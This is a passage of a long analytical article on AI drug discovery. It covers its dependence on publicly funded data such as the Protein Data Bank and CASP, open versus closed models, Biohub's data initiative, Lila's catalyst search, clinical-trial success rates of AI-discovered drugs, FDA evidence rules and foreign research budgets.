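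Private capital also doesn't have to stay in the United States. Isomorphic has an office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but its headquarters are in London. Its backers include American venture firms and three government-backed funds: MGX of Abu Dhabi, Temasek of Singapore and the UK Sovereign AI Fund. Some of the "private" money in AI drug discovery is therefore public money that other countries invest in return for a share of the profits.

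## What AI drug discovery takes from public science

AI drug discovery relies on biological data that governments paid for, and no company has publicly shown that its own data can replace them. Governments spent most of that money years ago and the data are free to everyone, so a budget cut today can't take away the existing data, but it can slow the supply of new measurements. Today's models need new measurements most in the areas where they still fail.

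### How researchers build a biology model

Developers start with measurements, such as the shapes of proteins or how cells behave after someone switches off a gene, and train a neural network on them. The network makes a prediction, software calculates how far it is from the measured answer, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. These steps repeat millions of times.

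Developers then test the network on cases it wasn't trained on, because a network can do well on familiar examples just by storing the answers. Finally, they adapt the general model to one job, such as designing antibodies, by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

Public money pays for much of the measuring and has paid for some of the most important testing. Companies pay for most of the large-scale training, which needs expensive processors, and for the adapting, which leads to products. The NIH's budget therefore has little direct effect on training and adapting, where NVIDIA and its customers do most of their work, but both depend on laboratory measurements.

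### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines which molecules can attach to it. Reading the sequence of amino acids is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Scientists have to grow crystals of the protein and fire X-rays at them, or freeze the protein and photograph it with an electron microscope. For half a century, biologists tried to calculate the shape from the sequence instead.

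They could eventually do it because they had kept their results in one place, the Protein Data Bank. This free archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds roughly a quarter of a million. More than 60,000 scientists have given it data without charge, and users download about 10 million files a day, according to Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*. Rutgers University leads the American part of the archive, which received about $7 million a year between 2019 and 2023 from the National Science Foundation, the NIH and the Department of Energy, and has since won a larger renewal. Partners in Europe and Japan have their own funders.

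The archive costs little to run because its budget doesn't cover the experiments behind its structures. Its managers have estimated that an average structure costs about $100,000 to determine, so redoing the whole collection would cost around $25 billion, or half of the NIH's annual budget. Governments and charities in many countries paid for most of the experiments, usually through grants to study one protein or one disease. If the laboratories that contribute structures lost their grants, the archive would run short of new ones even if Congress doubled its budget.

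#### The contest that tested the predictions

In 1994 the biologists John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis launched CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years. The organisers ask experimental laboratories for structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Entrants predict the structures from the sequences alone, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. Researchers had previously tested their methods mostly on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful work of that kind can drift towards the known answer.

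UVA Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* explains that the main score measures the share of a protein's amino acids that a prediction puts in nearly the right place. The score is the average of the percentages that fall within four set distances of their measured positions. A prediction that puts 60% of them within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), 80% within 2, 96% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 84 out of 100. Moult regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment.

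DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in 2020. DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank and on public databases of protein sequences. The sequences helped because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a change in the other as the protein evolves. Comparing the same protein across many species therefore suggests which parts lie close together.

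*AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* presents CASP's groundwork as critical to this success. The case for the archive is stronger, because DeepMind would have had nothing to train on without it, whereas a rich company could have arranged some kind of blind test for itself. CASP mainly gave the whole field an agreed problem and a score that outsiders believed. The archive and CASP did not benefit only Americans, since DeepMind is a London company, though Google owns it.

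#### Where the predictions still fail

CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) reports that progress seemed to level off in the 2024 round. It calls antibodies attached to their targets "a major failure area" for deep learning. Predictions of how small drug-like molecules sit in a protein were often less accurate than experiments, especially when few similar examples existed. Predictions of RNA structures were worse. It also lists two other weak spots: proteins in cell membranes, which include many drug targets, and viral proteins with few known relatives.

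Most of these are areas with little public data. More experiments would help there more than more computing power would, which is good evidence that AI drug discovery still needs new public data as well as old.

The 2026 contest focused mainly on these problems. A joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including immune complexes, as Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Its software runs several prediction engines at once and picks the most promising result. First place means the team beat the other entrants, but its antibody predictions may still have been far from the real structures.

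General-purpose AI agents haven't removed the need for these databases either. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well coding agents could predict protein structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts, so someone still has to check the answers against experiments.

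#### The end of CASP's grant

The NIH paid for CASP from 1994 to 2025. The last known grant for the contest, to the University of California, Davis, ended on 31 May 2025 and was worth $638,990 in fiscal year 2024, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The agency spends that much in about seven minutes. Even if the contest had received that amount every year since 1994, the total would be only about $20 million.

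The grant reached its planned end date, unlike the grants that the administration stopped midway. The CASP contest still went ahead in 2026, with more than 100 research centres taking part and a conference in Rome at the end of November. It isn't clear who pays for it now. CASP's website still credits the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences, but that may be left over from the old grant.

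CASP's survival is mildly reassuring, because it shows that a respected contest can get through a gap in funding. But CASP costs very little to run and relies on laboratories volunteering their unpublished work. A laboratory that has to buy equipment and pay ten people can't last long without funding.

### Open and closed models

DeepMind made AlphaFold 2 free to use, along with predicted structures for some 200 million proteins. Google gained prestige but little direct revenue, and the decision by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reportedly caused friction inside the company, according to Scientific American. In 2026 DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors moved to other projects, including Google's Gemini language models, and some went to Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery. Nearly a quarter have left DeepMind, according to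 The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

The company may have reorganised the team because its best-known project was finished. Still, biologists would be unwise to count on another public release of similar importance, especially as Isomorphic keeps its newest design engine private.

This is the background to Powell's argument in Aspen against relying only on closed models. She has a good point about small companies and universities, few of which can afford to train a large model from scratch. With an open model, they can build on someone else's work, inspect the model, and adapt it to their own data without sending that data to a competitor.

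Lazarus reports that, besides general biology models, NVIDIA invests in open models for designing antibodies and in models that combine several kinds of data. It also worked with the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, on Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA from more than 100,000 species. Kerravala lists other NVIDIA software for biology, such as MONAI for medical images and Parabricks for analysing genomes. Much of the collection makes NVIDIA's processors faster at this kind of work.

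NVIDIA gains more from openness than a few extra sales. Google designs its own AI chips and trained AlphaFold on them. If one closed Google model came to dominate biology, much of the computing would run on chips NVIDIA doesn't make. Thousands of companies adapting open models are much better customers for NVIDIA, and they have less power to bargain over prices.

Powell's argument is therefore convenient for NVIDIA, but it is probably also right. Open models don't solve the shortage of data, however, because an open model trained on the public record has the same gaps as a closed one trained on that record. Evo 2 could cover so many species only because scientists had already sequenced them and published the results.

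### Whether companies can make the data themselves

Some companies, however, argue that public data matter less every year because their own automated laboratories produce better data. Lila has built its business on this idea. Public data come from thousands of laboratories with different methods, and some of the data are wrong. A robotic laboratory can repeat an experiment thousands of times in the same way and record the failures, which academics seldom publish. The company can also have its model select the next experiment, so that the laboratory collects the data that would improve the model most.

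Drug companies also hold decades of unpublished structures showing their own compounds attached to proteins. CASP found the public methods weak at predicting such structures, so there is good reason to expect private data to help.

It is hard to say how much a company's own data helps. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without that data and score both versions on blind cases. The companies that could do this have little reason to publish the result, so their spending is a better clue to the data's value than their claims.

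In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Isomorphic and Meta agreed to put $300 million into a shared data project run by Biohub, a non-profit research institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. In Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026), Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said that the task meant "scaling past the limits of what any single organization can produce today". Jaderberg was promoting the project, so his statement alone is weak evidence that no company can produce enough data by itself. But a company that could do so would be unlikely to pay for data that its rivals will also get.

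The same deal shows how much companies value having data to themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push* that commercial funders get one year of exclusive access before Biohub releases the results. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, said there had to be "some incentive for commercial players". The arrangement seems fair, since a year's lead is useful in AI but short in drug development, and the data then become public.

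Other AI companies are also starting to pay for measurements. KSL's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push* reports that Anthropic has opened a wet lab (a laboratory for experiments on living material) and that the OpenAI Foundation has a grant programme of more than $125 million for biological and medical datasets. The public share of new data may well fall. Private laboratories seem most likely to outdo public ones on narrow questions that lead to a product, such as how tightly a family of compounds binds to one protein, but they have shown much less about the causes of disease.

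### What the federal government is adding

US agencies now call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. When the NIH (2026) announced its part in the Biohub project, it referred to "SI-ready" data, while Biohub's announcement on the same day used "AI-ready" for the same thing. The term doesn't mean that the NIH has built, or plans to build, a machine more intelligent than people.

Fierce Biotech reports in *HHS joins Trump's artificial intelligence Genesis Mission* that the NIH-led Bio-Genesis Mission is the centrepiece of the health department's part in the Genesis Mission. According to the NIH, it so far consists of research challenges on childhood cancer and on new uses for generic drugs, a computing platform shared with the Department of Energy, and the partnership with Biohub. The agency also wants to train scientists who know both biology and AI. The plans are sensible, but the NIH specified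 no new funding for them in either of its October announcements.

The Department of Energy's OPAL project links robotic laboratories, AI agents and shared data, and is developing biology foundation models, according to Berkeley Lab's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery* (2026). Its uses include agriculture and critical mineral recovery, so only part of it will help medicine. Some members of Congress want a permanent system. The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) would connect government datasets and rate their quality.

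#### The $1.8 billion for Biohub's data project

Biohub started the Virtual Biology Initiative in April 2026 to collect the data for a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a living cell will respond to a drug or a change in its genes. In October it announced that commitments had reached $1.8 billion, a total that combines very different kinds of contributions.

| Contributor | Contribution | Whose money | New in October? |
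|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | Philanthropic | No, pledged in April |
| Department of Energy | Over $500 million across five years | Public | Newly announced, but perhaps from existing budgets |
| NIH | Data that cost over $500 million to produce | Public | No, already spent |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic and Meta | $300 million | Commercial | Yes |

At most about $800 million of this was new in October, and only the companies' $300 million was clearly new. The Department of Energy's share comes through the Genesis Mission, for which the White House had announced more than $5 billion in July, so that total may already include it. Spread evenly, the department's share is a little over $100 million a year, or 0.2% of the NIH's budget.

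Philanthropic and commercial money are also less separate than the table suggests. Zuckerberg runs Meta and funds Biohub, and Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and Isomorphic. All of the private money in the total therefore comes from Zuckerberg and Alphabet.

The NIH's row is relabelled money, because the agency is contributing data that taxpayers have already paid for. The contribution still has value. Biohub will put the datasets into a standard form so that a model can learn from them together, which is tedious but valuable work. It also means that a leading AI project in biology began by collecting data from earlier public programmes.

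Existing datasets cover hundreds of millions of cells, but Rives told Reuters that an accurate model would need billions and eventually trillions. Biohub will spend $400 million of its own $500 million on better ways of measuring cells, including microscopes that can image millions of them in living tissue. Rives expects a first dataset in about a year and accurate models within five. The five-year forecast looks optimistic, since scientists still disagree about whether a virtual cell is possible.

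They also have to agree on a test. In June 2025 the Arc Institute started the Virtual Cell Challenge, a competition modelled on CASP. Entrants predict how cells respond to changes in their genes. Yusuf Roohani, one of the challenge's founders, said in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that CASP had "really formalized" the protein problem. Cells will be harder to formalise. Most proteins have one main shape that an experiment can reveal, but a cell's response depends on its type, age and neighbours, and on what the scientist chose to measure.

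### Whether AI money can replace ordinary grants

The new federal money is too small to replace much NIH funding. At $500,000 a year per project, $100 million a year would support 200 laboratories, while the NIH makes more than 56,000 awards a year. Two years of the Department of Energy's contribution would cover about a twentieth of the estimated $4.4 billion in buying power that the NIH lost to rising costs.

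Philanthropy also contributes. In September 2026 the Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation created from the estate of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, gave three Seattle institutions $95 million for AI in biology, according to UW Medicine's *AI BioDesign project aims to adapt nature’s design rules* (2026). The institutions will release their models and data openly, according to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*. Biohub plans to have 10,000 graphics processors by 2028, more than almost any university could afford. Such gifts strengthen American science, but donors choose the subjects, and AI is currently popular with them.

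The money also pays for different work. Bradley Moore of the University of California, San Diego, studies chemicals that marine microbes make, some of which might become medicines. He still has several federal grants, but when payments came late he used old royalties and discretionary money from companies, and he let his team shrink from 18 people to 12, as The Wall Street Journal (2026) reports. One laboratory can't represent the whole country, but a project that measures billions of human cells would not restore those six positions or study his microbes.

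There is, however, a serious argument for planned surveys. Ordinary grants produce data in thousands of incompatible forms, so a planned survey might improve a model more per dollar. Surveys can also find drug targets. A routine comparison of healthy and diseased cells today would quickly reveal the faulty gene that led to Gleevec. If a virtual cell works even moderately well, it could make every remaining laboratory more productive, and moving some money to shared data would then be wise.

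However, a survey records only what its designers decide to measure, and ordinary laboratories still have to find out whether a suspected gene causes the disease or is merely associated with it. AI spending usefully supplements these laboratories' grants but does not adequately replace them.

The harm from a bad trade would appear slowly. Scientists add roughly 15,000 structures a year to the Protein Data Bank, about 6% of the total. If they added a tenth fewer, the archive would be 0.6% smaller after a year than otherwise, and no AI company would notice. The loss would matter more if the missing structures were the antibody complexes and membrane proteins that the models most lack. Even then, American companies and their competitors in London and Tianjin could keep building good models for years from data that earlier budgets paid for.

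## What AI has delivered in drug discovery so far

AI has made the search for new molecules faster, and drugs found with its help seem to pass the first safety trials more often than others. Nobody has yet shown that they are more likely to help patients. A survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), found that none had won full FDA approval by the end of July 2026. The trial results don't yet show the turning point that von Maltzahn expects.

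### How Lila runs the scientific method

Lila's search for a better way to split water is the clearest example of the Aspen speakers' five steps (pose a question, gather context, observe, reason, act). An electrolyser uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. In one important type, the electrode that gives off oxygen sits in acid that corrodes most materials, so manufacturers rely almost entirely on iridium and ruthenium, which are very rare. Jenewein, Habib Zadeh and colleagues (2026), who work for Lila, describe its search for a replacement in *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts*.

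The aim was to find other mixtures of metal oxides that would work well and last. Software trained statistical models on every result so far to predict a mixture's performance from its ingredients and preparation. An agent then decided whether to explore unfamiliar mixtures or improve on good ones, and a language model picked the next experiment from a shortlist. Machines deposited thin films of the chosen metals. Instruments passed a current through each film in sulphuric acid for ten minutes, put it through a stress test and measured how much metal had dissolved. The measurements went into the database, and the next round began.

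A round takes at least 22 hours. Robots and software do more than 90% of the laboratory work, but people still carry samples between machines, start the instruments and review some of the candidates. Lila tested about 240 catalysts a week and had tested 2,942 by the time it published.

The language model would have done badly alone. The best catalysts contained palladium, which chemists had little reason to try, so the team replayed the search with several methods to see how soon each would reach it. Lila's agent had to try 11 groups of materials for a 90% chance of reaching palladium, while random choice needed 18. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, choosing from general knowledge, never picked palladium in 50 tries. When the researchers told it the result of each choice, it reached palladium a quarter of the time at best. A fixed search rule with no language model needed only 10 groups, though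 Lila's agent was better at improving the catalysts overall.

Newer language models might do better, but the result still counts against the comparison with Claude Code, because the published literature was misleading and only new measurements could correct it. An agent for biology will often face the same problem.

### The claim of record catalysts

Von Maltzahn gave a more dramatic account in Aspen. Lazarus reports that Lila's catalysts outperform the precious metals that industry now uses and are "the highest-performing catalysts on record". Von Maltzahn said that a third of the agents' suggestions had at first made no sense to his Caltech-trained team.

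The paper came out three months later, supports a narrower claim, and may not describe the same catalysts. Lila's best material, palladium oxide with traces of indium and manganese, ran for more than 1,000 hours and kept 96% of its palladium. A ruthenium film lost 41% of its metal in 661 hours and began to peel off. However, the ruthenium film was slightly more efficient at the start, needing 0.41 volts above the theoretical minimum compared with 0.45 for Lila's material.

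Outlasting ruthenium is a fairly modest achievement, because ruthenium oxides "lack stability in acid", as Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Stable acidic oxygen-evolving catalyst discovery through mixed accelerations*. The usual standard is iridium, which Lila left out of its main comparison. A team from Northwestern University and Toyota's research institute, TRI, says it has a cheaper catalyst that matches iridium. Lila also ran its long test at a small fraction of the current that commercial electrolysers use, and industry needs catalysts that last for many thousands of hours.

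Palladium, like iridium, is a precious metal. John Gregoire, who leads Lila's physical sciences work, had aimed to avoid iridium "or comparably scarce and expensive materials", according to Latitude Media's *This superintelligence platform just raised 200m in seed funding*. The world produces more than ten times as much palladium as iridium, so the discovery would ease the shortage. But Lila's best candidates without any precious metal were mostly cobalt and failed within four hours. The company has found an unexpected and possibly useful family of materials, but it has not published evidence of a record.

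#### Why a catalyst is easier than a medicine

Gregoire called the catalyst a "tractable problem" because there was "only one critical material to be discovered". Researchers can also measure nearly everything that matters about a catalyst in the laboratory. A film that works in acid for 1,000 hours already does much of what it needs to do. In drug discovery, a test can show that a molecule binds firmly to a protein, but chemists only hope that the test is relevant to a disease, and they may learn years later that it wasn't.

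Even with the catalyst, AI sped up only the screening. The 1,000-hour test still took about six weeks. The equivalent for a lung drug is treating hundreds of patients for a year.

Lila has also made a claim about medicine. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) credits Lila's system with mRNA therapies "that outperform existing commercial candidates". Such therapies would be much more relevant to Powell's warning than a catalyst, but they would have to outperform their competitors in patients to count as better medicines.

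### Rentosertib, the best test so far

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK that promotes scarring, and to design the molecule that blocks it. The company says it found both in under 18 months. Most other AI drugs in trials act on targets that biologists had already identified, so rentosertib is a fuller test of what AI can do in drug discovery.

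Its Phase 2a trial, an early, small form of Phase 2, enrolled 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites. Doctors randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and patients could stay on their usual medicines. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* gives the doses as 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day. The trial mainly tested safety. Patients tolerated the drug, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

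The trial also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The increase is striking because the established drugs only slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual results could change the average a lot, and the trial lasted 12 weeks, which is short for a disease that develops over years.

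Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in the Phase 3 trial had received a dose. The trial is meant to enrol about 320 people and treat them for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so the first proof that AI can pick a target and design a successful drug for it may come around 2030.

Insilico calls this the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The American company Generate:Biomedicines could dispute that, since it began a Phase 3 trial of an asthma antibody in December 2025. Generate used AI to engineer the antibody to stay in the body for a long time, and its half-life is about 89 days. Generate's two trials will enrol about 1,600 patients, five times as many as Insilico's.

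### Zasocitinib and the problem of definition

Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is further along than either drug. In December 2025, Takeda announced that the pill had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials and said it would apply for approval. People who want an early success for AI often cite zasocitinib.

How much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics developed the molecule with software from Schrödinger, which mainly calculates the physical forces between a molecule and a protein, with machine learning as a supplement. Biologists already knew the target, an immune protein called TYK2, and the FDA had approved another pill against it in 2022. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help chemists refine a molecule, but it offers very little evidence on whether AI can work out what causes a disease.

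### Programmes that companies dropped

The failures are more numerous than the late-stage successes, as they are in all drug development. These are some of the best known.

| Drug and developer | Disease | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Dropped in 2022 after Phase 1 |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Safe, but missed its goals for itch and inflammation in 2023 |
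| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Dropped in 2025 after Phase 2 |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Blood cancer | Stopped in 2025 after two deaths related to treatment |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Failed in an early trial |

DSP-1181 was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020. Its makers finished the exploratory research in less than 12 months, against an industry average of about four and a half years. They dropped the drug even though it seemed safe, which shows that fast early research doesn't guarantee success. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* points out that companies often stop programmes for commercial reasons, so the decision doesn't prove that the molecule was bad.

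Recursion's decision was harder. Lesions shrank in 50% of patients on a high dose of REC-994 and 28% of those on placebo, but *AI in Drug Discovery* describes the drug's efficacy as limited. The result for Verge's AI-identified candidate was clearer. A blood marker that researchers expected to fall during treatment rose instead. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, counts it among the field's high-profile setbacks.

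Some programmes have produced encouraging early results. Another Recursion drug reduced the number or size of intestinal polyps by a median of 43% after 13 weeks in people with an inherited condition, and a cancer drug from Iambic Therapeutics shrank tumours in 28% of patients with measurable tumours. But individual cases can't show whether AI drugs do better than others, because roughly nine in ten drugs fail regardless of how they were discovered.

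### Success rates in trials

The most widely quoted count of AI-discovered drugs in trials dates from 2024. Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies founded on AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Their definition was broad and, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, included new molecules, biologics and vaccines, old drugs for which AI found a new use, and drugs against targets that AI had picked. Of the 24 drugs that had finished Phase 1, 21 succeeded (about 87%), as did four of the ten that had finished Phase 2.

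The newest figures come from the data company IQVIA. In *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) reports a 75% Phase 1 success rate for drugs developed with AI over the latest three years, well above the rate for other drugs from similar companies. Phase 2 rates were about the same with and without AI, and too few drugs had completed Phase 3 to compare. IQVIA counted only programmes at small companies in which it could verify that AI had helped to find the target, design the molecule or choose the disease, rather than relying on companies' claims. Roland calls the sample "relatively small" but gives no number.

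Any such estimate can draw on only a few drugs. A third count, Haque and Sai-Palm's *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, prepared for a 2026 cancer conference, found 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed Phase 1 and only eight had completed Phase 2. In the 2024 count, AI-discovered molecules made up about 1% of all drugs in clinical development, according to IntuitionLabs.

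These samples are small, so the success rates are very uncertain. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 AI drugs succeeded, which means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%. Even the bottom of that range is above the historical rate of 40% to 65%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the result. In Phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of 12% to 74%. That range is too wide to show that AI drugs do as well as other drugs in Phase 2, let alone better.

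People also disagree about the ordinary Phase 2 success rate. Most reviews give a historical rate close to 40%, which would leave AI with no advantage. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the research firm PitchBook uses a current average of 29%, which would make the AI drugs' four out of ten a good result. IQVIA compared AI drugs with other drugs from the same kind of company in the same years, which is a fairer test than either, and found no difference.

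#### Why the advantage may stop at Phase 1

Phase 1 trials mostly test the molecule itself, including whether it is safe and how long it stays in the body. Phase 2 trials test whether acting on the molecule's target helps people with the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from the 2024 count that AI has become good at making molecules with suitable drug properties but can't yet predict whether hitting a given target will benefit patients.

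*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a less flattering explanation from Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, the companies chose easier problems, and the software deserves less of the credit. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the outcomes in the 2024 count came from the companies themselves, which have good reason to announce successes promptly. Both objections are reasonable. Settling the first would require comparing AI and conventional drugs against the same kinds of target, and nobody seems to have done that with enough drugs.

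### Where the time and the failures are

To see how much each kind of improvement would matter, suppose 100 drugs enter trials, 60% pass Phase 1, 30% of those pass Phase 2, and 60% of those pass Phase 3. On average, about 11 would succeed.

| Illustrative case | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 | Pass Phase 3 | Discovery stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 18 | 10.8 | 4 years |
| Discovery twice as fast | 60 | 18 | 10.8 | 2 years |
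| Phase 1 success rate of 75% | 75 | 22.5 | 13.5 | 4 years |
| Phase 2 success rate of 40% | 60 | 24 | 14.4 | 4 years |

Halving the time spent on discovery would save two years but prevent none of the 89 failures. Raising the Phase 2 success rate by ten percentage points would give about 14 successful drugs, a third more than before.

The third row shows a benefit that sceptics tend to miss. A better Phase 1 success rate yields a quarter more drugs, provided that the additional drugs that pass are as good as the others. If AI were only helping weak drugs through the safety trial, they would fail in Phase 2 and lower its success rate, but Roland reports that this hasn't happened. So AI may already be raising the number of successful drugs a little, although the gain won't be visible in approvals for years. The Boston Consulting Group also expects a positive but modest overall effect, according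 to ProMarket.

The two years saved are harder to keep, because a company could lose much of that time looking for trial patients. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) estimates that a successful drug takes an average of 10.5 years from Phase 1 to approval, while CBO assumes seven. Either way, most of the wait comes after the stage that AI shortens. Roland reports that development times grew in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, because companies left longer gaps between trials and the trials themselves ran longer, partly due to slow enrolment.

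Faster discovery could still produce more medicines if companies used the saved time to start more programmes. If 200 drugs entered trials, about 22 would succeed at the original rates. But this would require funding twice as many trials and finding twice as many patients, which is why Teslo and Chertman want cheaper trials before anything else.

Better knowledge of disease would do more to raise the Phase 2 success rate. Between 40% and 50% of trial failures happen because the drug doesn't work well enough in people, and about 30% because of side effects, according to bearablylight's *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*. The trial record therefore supports the part of the warning about public research on targets.

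### What the record can't yet show about timing

The drugs that had finished Phase 2 by the end of 2023 began as projects several years earlier, many of them before AlphaFold 2, and AI has improved greatly since. Their four successes out of ten therefore reflect tools that companies have largely replaced, and are not a good reason to dismiss the technology. A molecule designed with today's best models will probably finish Phase 2 in the early 2030s.

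Because of the same delay, von Maltzahn has no trial results to support his forecast. Predicted dates in this field have also slipped before. Demis Hassabis first said Isomorphic Labs would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025, and later moved the date to the end of 2026.

Whether the turning point comes in 2027 or 2032 matters less for the NIH budget than the Aspen speakers suggested. Research funded now may take a decade or more to contribute to a drug, so its findings would reach companies after either date. The case for steady funding therefore doesn't depend on this being the worst year for a cut.

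### Whether regulators will accept evidence from computers

Lazarus asks how a company can get FDA approval for an AI-designed molecule when nobody can trace the training data behind it. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the FDA judges a drug by how the company makes it and what it does in animals and people, and has never required an explanation of where the idea came from. Insilico's AI-designed drugs go through the usual FDA process. In July 2026 the agency gave one of them, for a cancer of the lining of the lungs, a Fast Track designation, which allows closer contact with reviewers and can speed up the process.

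The FDA is more demanding when a company wants to use AI to produce the evidence itself. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance covering models that support claims about safety, effectiveness or quality, but not models used in drug discovery. A company first has to state what question the model answers and what other evidence bears on it. The FDA then asks for more proof of reliability if the decision depends heavily on the model or if a mistake could hurt patients. For example, a model might predict which trial participants are unlikely to have a dangerous reaction, so that they can go home instead of staying in hospital for observation. The company would have to test this model thoroughly, because someone could die at home if it were wrong.

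For years the FDA has routinely accepted computer models of how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs. Companies use them to predict whether two medicines will interact, sometimes in place of a separate trial. A 2022 law clarified that companies may also use computer models and tests on human cells instead of some animal studies before Phase 1. These methods save time and animals, but companies still have to prove that a new drug works in patients.

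Powell expects that to change. She told the Aspen audience that a "digital twin", a computer model of human biology, could become precise enough for regulators to accept its simulations as evidence. "We're just not there yet," she said. She is right about the present, and Phase 2 success rates are a simple way to track progress. A company with such a model would use it long before the FDA accepted its results, to avoid paying for trials of drugs that were going to fail. Its drugs would then pass Phase 2 far more often than four times in ten.

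## Whether Europe and Asia are gaining on the United States

China is gaining on the United States in drug development, and by some counts it now starts more new drugs in human trials. Europe is spending more on research but losing ground in trials. Powell was roughly right that both are "leaning in", but so far only China has the results to match. China's rise began about a decade before the recent squeeze on NIH grants, so the squeeze can explain almost none of it.

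### What other governments spend

No other government has a medical research agency close to the size of the NIH. Most of the foreign budgets in the table cover research of every kind, while the NIH funds only medicine, so the table makes foreign spending on medical research look larger than it is. The dollar figures are rough conversions.

| Programme | Dollars a year | Change | Fields | Status |
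|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, fiscal year 2026 | $47 billion | up 1% | Medicine | Law |
| EU's Horizon Europe, 2021–2027 | $16 billion | up 24% on the previous seven years | All | Adopted |
| Its successor, 2028–2034 | $29 billion | up 83% | All | European Commission proposal, July 2025 |
| Britain, four years to 2029–30 | $29 billion | up about 10% over the period | All, including defence | Government spending plan |
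| South Korea, 2026 | $25 billion | up almost 20% | All | Adopted |
| Singapore, 2026–2030 | $6 billion | up about 30% on the previous five years | All | Government plan |
| China's National Natural Science Foundation, 2022 | $4.5 billion | up 5% | All, about a third of it life sciences and health | Adopted |

Even if the European Union spent all of Horizon Europe on medicine, the programme would be only a third of the size of the NIH. Its 24% increase comes to about 3% a year, not much more than inflation. The proposed successor would be a real change, but member governments and the European Parliament have to agree to it, and they often trim what the Commission asks for. Europe's national governments fund far more research than the EU does, and some, including France and Finland, have set money aside to recruit scientists from abroad.

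South Korea's large increase partly reverses a deep cut that an earlier government made in 2024. Japan's medical research agency, AMED, is among the world's largest, according to ITIF, but its annual budget is less than a twentieth of the NIH's. ITIF estimates that foreign governments together now match or exceed American public spending in the field. Powell's claim about spending therefore holds for growth and for the rest of the world combined, but no single country spends nearly as much as the United States.

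China's public spending is the hardest to compare, because its central government, provinces, cities and state funds all pay for research. ITIF compares the $110 billion that the Chinese government spent on research in 2023 with $65 billion for "intramural" research by the US government. The US figure is too low for a fair comparison, because it covers only research that agencies do in their own laboratories and so leaves out most of what the NIH spends.

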